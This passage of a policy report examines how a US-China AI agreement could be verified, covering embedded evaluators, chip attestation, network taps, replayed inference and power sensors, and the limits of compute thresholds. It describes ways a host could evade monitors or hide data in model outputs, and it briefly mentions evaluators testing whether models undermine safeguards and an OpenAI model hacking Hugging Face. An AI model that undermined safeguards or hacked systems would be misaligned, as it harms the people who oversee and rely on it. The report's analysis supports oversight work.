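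OpenAI followed on 16 November with a more restricted pilot, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on that announcement, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Terms |
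|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in one very large training run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no publication of results on internal-only models |

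Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the individual evaluators and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The pilot also falls short of GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter.

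Anthropic has therefore largely begun to do what it promised, while OpenAI has so far delivered something narrower. Neither case shows that an American company would accept inspectors from China. The companies chose the evaluators, who are mostly American specialists and do not answer to a rival government. OpenAI can reject an individual evaluator on security grounds, an obvious objection to a Chinese official. Choussat and Khoja want foreign inspectors to read records that include the messages OpenAI withholds from these evaluators.

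Beijing did not match the September promises. White reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed the American calls for a slowdown as fearmongering and said China had no plans to slow its own development. Even allied governments do not always get access to American models. Around the same time, Anthropic decided not to submit its latest Mythos model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing.

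## Technical checks that reveal little

An inspector who reads a company's messages learns much more than whether the company is keeping an agreement. Supporters of technical checks want machines to examine the sensitive material and report only whether a narrow claim is true. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds equipment for these checks, gives three examples of such claims in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*: that certain chips are running only inference, that a company is using a particular model that has passed agreed tests, and that a training run is following agreed code and data.

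### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into two tasks. An outsider has to confirm that the computing a country declares happened as described and followed the rules, and that no undeclared computing took place in known or hidden data centres. The proposal covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

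Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence for these tasks. One consists of security features inside AI chips. Two use separate devices, one with network taps that copy the data travelling between chips and the other with sensors that measure physical quantities such as electric current. The sensor layer also needs trusted computers to repeat some of the declared work. The remaining three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

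The layers should be independent, so that one successful deception doesn't defeat them all. Suppose each of three layers would miss a particular violation 30 per cent of the time. If their failures are unrelated, all three will miss it 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But if all three take their data from the same chip, whoever controls that chip may fool them together, and the chance of a miss could stay at 30 per cent. Combining a chip's log with an inspector's power sensor is therefore better than using two logs written by the same software.

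Interviews and whistleblower programmes could begin with little preparation, but their success depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are. The technical layers need much more work. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until researchers solve a long list of hardware and software problems.

### Signed reports from chips

Attestation is a signed report from a chip about its own condition. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key. When the chip starts, it computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of its basic software and signs the hash with the key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the report came from that chip and that nobody has changed it since. With additional software, the chip could also sign a hash of the model it is running. An outsider could compare this with the hash of an approved model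 without seeing the model itself.

Cloud companies already offer attestation to customers who want to protect their data from the data centre's owner. Attestation is harder to trust in an agreement between rivals, because one of them may control the chip's manufacturer. If a Chinese data centre used Nvidia chips, Beijing would have to trust that an American product was reporting only what the agreement required. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected back doors in its H20 chip, though the company denied there were any. With Huawei chips, Washington would have to trust that nobody in China had kept copies of the secret keys.

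The security of a signed report also depends on the mathematics of its signature. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic 2026). They did not name the algorithms, so the announcement does not show whether anyone can forge an attestation report. Nvidia's H100, for example, signs its reports with an elliptic-curve key, an older method that many internet services also use.

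Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which are newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. A chip that signed its reports with one of these methods would avoid the newly found weaknesses. One of the standards builds its signatures entirely from hash functions, so the fact that it is unaffected offers some reassurance about the hashes that other verification methods use. Derek Johnson, in CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026), read the announcement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent. Even so, both companies plan to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027.

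The discovery complicates a US-China agreement because the companies reported the details to the US government. If an affected algorithm protects attestation, Washington may know which signed reports it can no longer trust while Beijing does not. An agreement could require post-quantum signatures, but chips already in use may contain older keys that nobody can replace. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies backed a faster move to the new standards. They included Google and Amazon, which design AI chips, but not Nvidia.

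### Taps, repeated work and clean memory

A network tap collects evidence from cables, so it does not require trusting the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design with taps on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The taps compute hashes of the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier (the party doing the checking), while the host keeps the original data. If the verifier later asks about a hash, the host must produce data that matches it.

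The host will worry that the tap is a spying device. Cankaya and colleagues therefore add a passive splitter, an optical part that divides a beam of light, to the cable that carries the hashes. The host receives a copy of everything the verifier receives and can confirm that it contains only hashes. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the equipment needs, so neither controls the result. With this arrangement, the two governments don't need to find a processor they both trust. The design still needs testing in hardware, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

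The taps cover what enters and leaves the building, so a company could still do forbidden work inside. It would have trouble getting the results out, but it could hide some information in the model's ordinary answers, because a verifier who repeats the model's work usually has to accept small differences in the answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips at full capacity could leak up to 40 megabits per second this way. At that rate, a one-terabyte model could leave in less than three days.

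Those differences arise because chips round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order gives a slightly different total. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by having the company and the verifier use the same random seed, the starting number that determines how a model chooses among likely words. More than 98 per cent of the tokens (words or parts of words) then match exactly. About 300 tokens are enough to detect that a company has swapped in a cheaper version of the model with more coarsely rounded weights. The company doesn't have to do any extra computing.

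*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) goes further, with a method that removes the differences. The company has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and how many requests it processed together. With this information, software on ordinary processors reproduced, to the last bit, the internal calculations of a small model run on four types of Nvidia chip. Anyone repeating a calculation can therefore check for an exact match. The method works for inference unless the software adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya did not test it on training or on chips from other manufacturers.

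A zero-knowledge proof would protect secrets better, because it would prove mathematically that a computation was correct without anyone repeating it on the original data. But such proofs are very slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

A verifier can also check training by repeating samples of it. The company saves the state of the model at intervals, and the verifier restarts from one of these points and repeats a short stretch. In the protocol of *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), matching hashes confirm that nobody has altered the saved records, and a numerical comparison confirms that the computation was correct within a set tolerance. For a 100-step run on a model with 1.5 billion weights, *ReplayAudit* (2026) estimates that checking five steps would take about 1,500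 seconds of chip time, roughly a twentieth of the 29,600 seconds needed to check all 100.

Memory wiping removes anything a company may have stored on its machines before monitoring began. A verifier can fill a chip's memory with random data and then ask for the data back. If the chip returns all of it promptly, it had no room to keep a hidden model. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, but the wipe must also cover the server's other memory and its storage drives. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes Nvidia's existing protected method for clearing a chip, in which a dedicated security processor carries out signed commands to overwrite memory. This helps keep one customer's data from the next, but a foreign verifier would have to trust that the chip had overwritten its memory.

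### A data centre that declares only inference

Suppose a company in China declares that it uses the 100,000 chips in its data centre only to run one finished model for customers. The United States wants to confirm this, and the company wants to keep its model and its customers' requests secret.

The company first gives the verifiers a hash of the model's weights and the other details needed to repeat its work. Inspectors count the chips, confirm that every outside connection passes through a tap, and oversee a wipe of the memory and drives. The company then loads the declared model.

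Say the data centre answers 100 million requests a day. The taps record a hash of every request and answer. At the end of the day, the two governments jointly draw 3,200 of these records at random. The hashes are already fixed, so the company cannot change the records after learning which ones the verifiers will check. It sends the original requests and answers for the sample, encrypted, to a small trusted cluster that both countries have inspected and continue to guard.

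The trusted cluster checks that the originals match the recorded hashes. It then runs the declared model on the same requests and compares its answers with the company's. American officials receive a pass or a fail and never see the requests, the answers or the weights. Even a pass or a fail can reveal a little if a verifier can choose the questions, so the two sides would have to agree on the test beforehand.

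If the company had falsified 0.1 per cent of its records, the sample would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one false record. Cankaya's estimates suggest that the daily check would need at least 30 server processors for requests of ordinary length, even if software had to imitate the company's chips. The computing power needed depends on the size of the sample, so a data centre with ten times as many customers would not need a larger trusted cluster.

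Suppose the company secretly used 20,000 of the chips to train a new model. If it served that model to customers, the answers would not match those of the declared model. If it sent the weights out through a tap, it would create records that could not have come from running the declared model. But the company could keep the new model inside the building and still pass. To detect the training itself, the verifiers would need something like the power sensors discussed below.

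A pass would also reveal nothing about why customers were using the model, since the records would match even if they were using it for automated AI research. To verify a limit on such research, the trusted cluster would have to classify the sampled requests by purpose, using a program that both governments accepted.

| Step | What it assumes | What happens if the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|
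| Count the chips | Inspectors have found every chip in the building | Hidden chips can do unrecorded work |
| Wipe the memory | The wipe reaches everything that can store a model | An undeclared model remains |
| Record the traffic | No data can bypass the taps, and the company keeps the originals | Results leave without a record, or nobody can check the hashes |
| Draw a sample | Neither side can predict or influence the choice | The company falsifies only the records that nobody will check |
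| Repeat the work | The company's technical details are complete and the trusted cluster is honest | Honest work fails or false work passes |
| Release the result | The trusted cluster has no other way to send information out | The rival obtains the model or customers' data |

### Looking for training in the electricity supply

Chips that train a model together repeatedly compute, exchange results and update the weights, and their electricity use rises and falls with each cycle. Inference has a less regular pattern. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp put a current sensor around the power cable of one H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 models and 25 other kinds of computing. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models that were not in its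 training data.

Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised the training in four ways. An improved classifier caught three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time, even though it had no examples of the disguise being tested. It caught the fourth and hardest 48 to 88 per cent of the time, and an additional rule raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so a company that used them would need more chips or time.

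An outside sensor has an important advantage over the readings that chips provide about themselves, because the company's own software supplies those readings and could falsify them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports a method that uses such readings and needs no new equipment. Its accuracy was about 98 per cent, falling to 43 per cent for the hardest disguise.

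A monitor can also learn the pattern of the declared work and raise an alarm at anything else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If every chip in a 100,000-chip data centre had such a monitor with the same false-alarm rate, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. They would need to combine the signals or investigate only persistent alarms. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because the chip was working for only about half an hour of the 8.8 hours.

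Measuring how much hidden work took place is harder than noticing it. A power meter records only a total:

energy used = declared work + hidden work + overhead

The energy a chip uses for a given number of operations depends on the numbers involved and the chip's settings. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that the energy for one common type of operation varied by a factor of two in tests. A meter reading could not show whether extra electricity had gone into energy-intensive declared work or into something else. On an Nvidia A100, they hid computation equal to 41 per cent of the chip's declared capacity. In their theoretical worst case, the figure was 116 per cent.

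Repeating the declared work and adding several other restrictions lowered the worst case to 5.9 per cent of capacity. One of those restrictions requires the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, and nobody yet has a deployable way to measure it independently. If these percentages applied to 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, hidden work would reach 10²⁶ operations in 28 days at 41 per cent of capacity and in 196 days at 5.9 per cent. Kimpson and colleagues measured single chips, so the figures for a whole data centre could be quite different.

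A single power meter for the whole building would be simpler to install and guard than one for every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that took 20 readings a second, and found that two would be enough. The method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. The best disguise escaped notice in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but over a full day the method caught at least 87 per cent of the runs that used it. In small experiments, that disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more computation to train a model equally well. These results are promising for a cheap instrument, but other work with a similar rhythm of power use could trigger false alarms, and the method has not been tested in a real data centre.

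### When the host attacks the monitors

The strongest reason to doubt all these methods is that the host owns the building and controls the staff, the electricity supply and most of the software. A government could also have skilled engineers work for years on defeating the monitors. The disguises in Kimpson's tests did not adapt to the detector, but a government's probably would. A few successful laboratory tests are therefore weak evidence of how often the equipment would catch a determined state.

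Verifiers can make such attacks harder by owning the sensors, sealing them against tampering and watching their installation. They also need to test the monitors regularly, because a sensor that raises no alarms may be broken. In Kimpson's experiment, the monitor failed to detect hidden training and raised no alarms after the recording of permitted work was contaminated. Kimpson recommends that verifiers witness the original recording and later run known examples of training to check whether the monitor detects them. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they compare a weapon with a reference warhead, because they must first establish that the reference is real.

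Independent checks also help because, as with false logs, a host would have to keep faked power readings consistent with all the other evidence. Disguises that slow training also reduce what a cheater gains, but a government with plenty of spare chips might accept the slowdown. The evidence so far supports using these tools to make large violations slower and riskier, but not relying on any one of them to stop a state that has full control of the site.

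### Trials and the Oxford timetable

Amodo is assembling a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200s, and is developing methods for power analysis and memory wiping. It also hosted the H200 that Gargiulo, Kulp and Kimpson used. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is running a test site with racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. There, a government-funded red team attacks the monitors, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This addresses the biggest gap in the evidence, because the attackers do not work for the people who designed the defences. Amodo's account of the two projects, which followed the industry's July letter, gives no error rates for either.

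*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, assesses how soon such methods could support an agreement. It compares what states could verify today with what they could verify after five years of serious work.

| Type of agreement | Example | Today | After five years of serious work |
|---|---|---|---|
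| Share knowledge | Information about AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share resources | AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | A joint international project | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to a dangerous computation | No | Maybe |
| Regulate data centres | Rules on training and inference | No | Yes |
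| Regulate weapons | Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The agreements that states could verify today resemble older arrangements for sharing technology or running joint institutions. Their limits are political, because a country that shares chips or knowledge must accept the risk of misuse. Verifying rules on data centres would need new equipment. Harack and colleagues propose installing special-purpose verification hardware in the data centres and building a separate facility that both sides have checked, where machines can examine sensitive data privately. They think this could be possible within a few years.

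This estimate is based on four pessimistic assumptions. The first is that developers can spread a large training run across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so small sites need checking as well as large ones. The second is that better algorithms may quickly increase what a given number of chips can do. The third is that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and the fourth is that a future treaty may have to cover that work in detail. A system that can handle all four should also handle an easier case. However, the timetable depends on a serious effort to develop and install the equipment, and so far the published trials involve single chips, simulations and a few racks.

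The estimates are least encouraging for weapons, which the two governments' commitment to human control would cover. Harack and colleagues expect that even five years of work would allow only limited verification, because weapons are mobile and politically sensitive.

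## Talks before any binding agreement

If reliable checks on data centres are still years away, the two governments could talk in the meantime without signing anything. Some American analysts recommend this because they think a binding agreement would harm the United States, since China could secretly break it while American companies obeyed. Others recommend it because they think an agreement is out of reach for now and that talks can make AI safer without one.

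### R Street's warning

The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that a deal would do harm. The institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, supports talks and a crisis channel but wants American negotiators to avoid any binding commitment. It says outsiders cannot tell a research programme that obeys an AI treaty from one that violates it, so a country that held back to comply would fall behind one that cheated. It cites two treaties to show how this could happen.

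The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. R Street notes that Japan withdrew in 1934 and built without restriction, after the other countries had spent years planning their navies around the treaty's limits.

Japan did leave the treaty, but it had to give two years' notice, so it remained bound until the end of 1936. It began building the giant battleship *Yamato* in November 1937. The limits had also favoured the Americans and the British, who could each have five tons of battleships for every three of Japan's. The treaties were only part of the reason for American naval weakness in the 1930s, because Congress had paid for fewer ships than they allowed. Once the limits ended, American shipyards far outbuilt Japan's.

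R Street's other example, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, supports its argument better. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme. The convention had no inspectors, and a country that suspected a violation could only complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site at Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992.

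Even in this case, the United States lost little by complying with the treaty, because President Richard Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, for reasons that did not depend on Soviet restraint. R Street also names Iraq as a violator, but Iraq did not ratify the convention until 1991, after it had built its weapons.

The Biological Weapons Convention is strong evidence against a treaty without checks, but the AI proposals described so far all include them. R Street's argument that a cheat would look like an honest party holds for some rules better than others. It is much closer to being right about a limit on automated research, which has few physical signs that outsiders can look for, than about a limit on large training runs, which do have such signs. Inspections also have critics. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the convention, arguing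 that it would expose secrets without catching cheats.

### Exchange first, rules later

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say they think the two countries lack the trust to negotiate a treaty. They propose instead that technical experts from government agencies meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce risks. The experts would start with a few dangers that both sides can treat as technical problems, such as AI help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Export controls and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda.

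Under MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal, neither side would offer one step in return for another. Their model is the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons. They say the two governments negotiated the timing and setting of that announcement, but each had its own reasons for keeping humans in control. They would put off red lines until the exchanges had restored some trust. They also want each government to send the right people. In Geneva in 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into trade and politics.

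Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would adopt safeguards because they serve its own security, whatever the other does. Talks would help each country learn from the other and see how seriously the other takes a danger. American officials cannot rely on Chinese assurances alone, but they can often tell from detailed questions whether the other side has thought the problem through. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that some former American officials also see the talks as a source of intelligence about China's advances and vulnerabilities.

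Such talks are at least politically possible. The September session took place while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

Parallel action needs no verification, because neither country's promise depends on the other's. It can improve safeguards, since a test that stops a model from helping terrorists make a pathogen protects the country that runs it even if its rival runs no tests. But it gives neither country a reason to slow down first, because a country that slows down alone for six months may lose its lead. Sheehan accepts that the approach may prove insufficient and would treat a binding agreement as a bonus.

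In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wanted the September talks to go further, though it did not expect them to produce a treaty. It wanted American officials to ask directly whether China would consider ways of slowing development in response to a "genuine security threat", a phrase from a CCTV post. The officials would begin with a technical briefing on a recent incident in which an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

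The centre hoped for five results:

- an emergency channel
- a shared definition of a genuine security threat
- a working group on pacing
- a commitment to publish research on keeping AI under control
- a joint statement from the two presidents

The September summit created the channel, but the official texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* mention only an exchange of views on risks and benefits, not the pace of AI development. On 8 September, Bessent had dismissed a pause because, he said, China would not pause. The centre saw some hope in that reasoning, since Chinese cooperation could remove his objection.

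The Institute for Progress (IFP) would use the dialogue to develop joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. For example, the two governments could test network taps and power sensors together before they had any rules to enforce.

### What a compute limit can miss

R Street also says that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. Compute comes closest, and inspectors could measure it. But both countries could obey a limit on training compute while their models became much more dangerous.

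One reason is that better algorithms and data reduce the computation needed to reach a given ability. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by the research group Epoch AI in February 2026, put the reduction at about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure was between twofold and fiftyfold. The table shows what this would mean for a run of 10²⁶ operations, which 100,000 chips could finish in 29 days at the speed used in earlier examples.

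| Yearly reduction in compute | Chips needed for the same ability in 29 days, after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Tenfold | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Fiftyfold | 2,000 | 40 |

Other estimates differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold improvement each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found a 16- to 60-fold improvement. MIRI measured the compute a developer needs to match an ability that another model already has, and matching an ability may be easier than reaching a new one. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so all these estimates come from limited data.

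A cap on the size of training runs might also slow the gains from better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some of the most important advances help large runs much more than small ones. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but the gain for very small runs could be only about twentyfold. If this pattern holds for modern models, countries that stop increasing the size of their runs will gain less from new algorithms. Epoch AI warns that the result extrapolates from experiments about 100,000 times smaller than the largest runs the paper discusses.

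A model trained with less compute can be more capable than one trained with more. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but did better on many useful tasks, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI had put more effort into post-training, teaching a smaller model to reason at length. Epoch estimates that such methods can cut the initial training needed for a given performance by a factor of about ten. Because of this change in method, a compute threshold set between the two models would have applied to GPT-4.5 but not to the more capable GPT-5. This case was probably an exception, since Epoch expected larger training runs to return with GPT-6.

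A threshold for single runs also leaves out most of a developer's research. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took about 10 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The share was about 12 per cent at Z.ai and about 23 per cent at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. Much of the rest went on experiments and generating training data.

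Developers can also get more from a finished model by letting it run for longer. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, and a program can check its answers. Making 22 attempts raises the chance of at least one correct answer to 90 per cent, without further training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that repeated attempts and longer reasoning might let a model trained with 10²⁴ operations match one trained with 10²⁶. The thresholds in the EU's AI Act and in Biden's revoked order do not count this kind of computing. Hardware is also improving for this use. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

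Automated research could speed up all these changes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026. In another project, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97 per cent of the performance lost through weak supervision, while two human researchers had recovered 23 per cent in about a week. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem. But the agents used only about $18,000 of computing, which is too little to trigger any compute threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, it would rent a 100,000-chip data centre for about five minutes.

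### Three replies

The simplest response is to lower the threshold as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, the two governments could divide the threshold by ten each year, but they would then need to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. At the chip speed used earlier, one chip performs about 1.3 × 10²² operations a year. A threshold that started at 10²⁶ would fall to that level in about four years, or in about 13 years at Epoch's slower rate and a little over two at its faster rate. Memory limits would make single-chip training harder than this suggests, but lowering the threshold would still only delay the problem.

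The governments could use that time to restrict the research that weakens the threshold. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would require some restrictions of this kind. Inspectors could interview the fairly small group of researchers who can advance the field. Interviews would work less well once AI could do the research.

A second reply is to monitor inference as well, for example by confirming that a data centre runs only approved models. Very long reasoning may need large clusters, which the agreement would already cover. But a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, so Barnett considers it much easier to prevent the training of a dangerous model than to contain it afterwards. Ansari reviewed 20 ways of governing inference and found that commercial technology supports 15 of them, but none was adequate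 against a capable state that operated the model itself. Monitoring would also miss many copies of models with published weights, the best of which are only four months behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

The third reply is that a warning system does not need an exact measure of capability. Ansari still considers training thresholds useful as a first screen. Under Daley's warning bargain, flagging a harmless run does little damage because the run can go ahead. An efficient run like GPT-5's could still fall below the threshold. The two sides could reduce that risk by adding other triggers, such as a developer's total number of chips or its models' scores on tests of dangerous abilities. This is the best of the three replies, but it only supports a duty to warn and does not justify a cap.

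Waiting also has risks. If building trust takes two years and efficiency improves tenfold a year, the eventual agreement will have to cover clusters one-hundredth the size of those it would cover today. Barnett warns that governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. Many of the preparations Barnett recommends, such as tracking chips and developing monitoring equipment, do not require a treaty, so each country could begin them as part of the parallel approach.

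### What would change their minds

R Street's argument would be much weaker if a skilled government team, in full control of a large data centre, repeatedly failed to hide a training run from independent monitors, and stronger if the team repeatedly succeeded. Such a trial would provide less evidence about whether monitors could detect forbidden automated research, because they would also have to distinguish it from permitted work.

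The Brookings and Carnegie authors might accept binding limits sooner if evaluators found that AI research was accelerating faster than safeguards and Beijing showed signs of interest. In Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), Singer suggests that China's September refusal to slow down may not last if Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. An early sign of this would be China reporting a serious incident through the new channel before the press found out.

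Supporters of a binding compute limit should watch how quickly smaller developers catch up. If teams with about 1,000 chips regularly trained models as good as the best from a year or two earlier, enforcing the limit would soon require checks on clusters too small and numerous to find. If they fell further behind, the limit could last long enough to be worth negotiating.

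## What verification would reveal to a rival

A country might refuse to host monitors even if they would catch every violation. While confirming the size of a training run, a foreign government might learn how many chips its rival has, how reliably they work and which of them the armed forces use. It could use that knowledge to catch up or to plan an attack. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this risk is the main reason countries seldom agree to limit weapons. The more familiar explanation is fear of cheating, but a country could ease its rival's fear by allowing inspections.

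### A floor and a ceiling on access

Coe and Vaynman model a dispute between two countries. The arming state can invest in a new weapon. The monitoring state can offer a settlement or take costly action, such as going to war or building its own weapons. After an offer, the arming state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, whether to accept, and whether to invest in secret. Each investment has some chance of producing the weapon. The monitoring state then receives a signal that may expose the investment, and openness makes exposure more likely.

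Without an agreement, the arming state stays closed and invests, and its rival may respond with arms or war. An agreement saves both sides these costs. The monitoring state can use the saving to reward compliance, and withdraws the reward if it discovers cheating. Leaving out the model's small discount for later periods, the arming state complies if:

(p + d(1 − p)) × reward ≥ p × gain − cost

Here p is the chance that one investment succeeds, and d is the chance that the monitoring state detects an investment that has not yet succeeded. The gain is the value of having the weapon rather than being caught and punished. The p on the left reflects an assumption that everyone learns of a successful weapon at once.

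Suppose p is 20 per cent, the gain is 100, the cost is 5 and the reward is 30. Cheating is then worth 15 on average, so the cheat must face at least an even chance of losing the reward, which requires d to be at least 37.5 per cent. The agreement needs no inspectors if satellites and spies can achieve this, but if they can manage only 20 per cent, the arming state has to allow inspections.

Monitoring also has an upper limit, because inspectors may recruit spies, find targets or discover weaknesses. Beyond some level of access, the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the agreement. The arming state can foresee this and will refuse such access. If the limit in this example were 50 per cent, any level of monitoring between 37.5 and 50 per cent would satisfy both countries. If it were 30 per cent, no level would. If access revealed nothing except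 compliance, there would be no upper limit, and in the model the two countries would always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results hold when both countries can arm.

The model rests on the assumption that a secretly trained AI system becomes known once it is finished, which is too optimistic. Without that assumption, the floor in the example rises from 37.5 to 62.5 per cent. The model also leaves out false alarms, which real sensors produce. Daley's duty to warn would lower the floor, however, because there is less to gain from a secret run when declared runs are allowed. If the gain fell to 60, the original floor would drop to about 4 per cent, though a weaker agreement would probably save less and so offer a smaller reward.

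Iraq, one of Coe and Vaynman's historical cases, had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The fear had some basis, as American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. Coe and Vaynman also describe how Britain resisted inspections between the world wars that would have exposed its military weaknesses, though the naval powers could still limit battleships because spies could count them.

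### Where data centres fall

Inspecting some technologies can reveal more to a rival than inspecting others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compared 24 military technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which affects how many unrelated secrets an inspector might see.

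| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles after 1970: limits without a dual-use problem | Warships: limits checked by outside intelligence |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear material: limits with intrusive inspections | Cyber and anti-satellite weapons: no agreed limits |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it. Their forecast concerns military AI systems, whose purpose may be visible only in the code. A large data centre is easy to recognise from its size and power supply, but the work inside it is not. The same chips may serve customers, researchers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces, so civilian and military uses are highly integrated. A rule about the number and location of large clusters therefore has more in common with the naval treaties, while a rule about what the chips compute is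 much closer to the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe's historical data cannot be used to test this, because they left out components such as microprocessors.

A technology can also move between groups. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as missiles. By the early 1970s space rockets had grown larger, missiles had moved into silos, and the United States had stopped demanding inspections. Governments could similarly confine large AI training runs to data centres that do no military or customer work. Inspectors there would see fewer unrelated secrets, but companies could no longer switch idle chips between jobs.

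### Separating the answer from the secret

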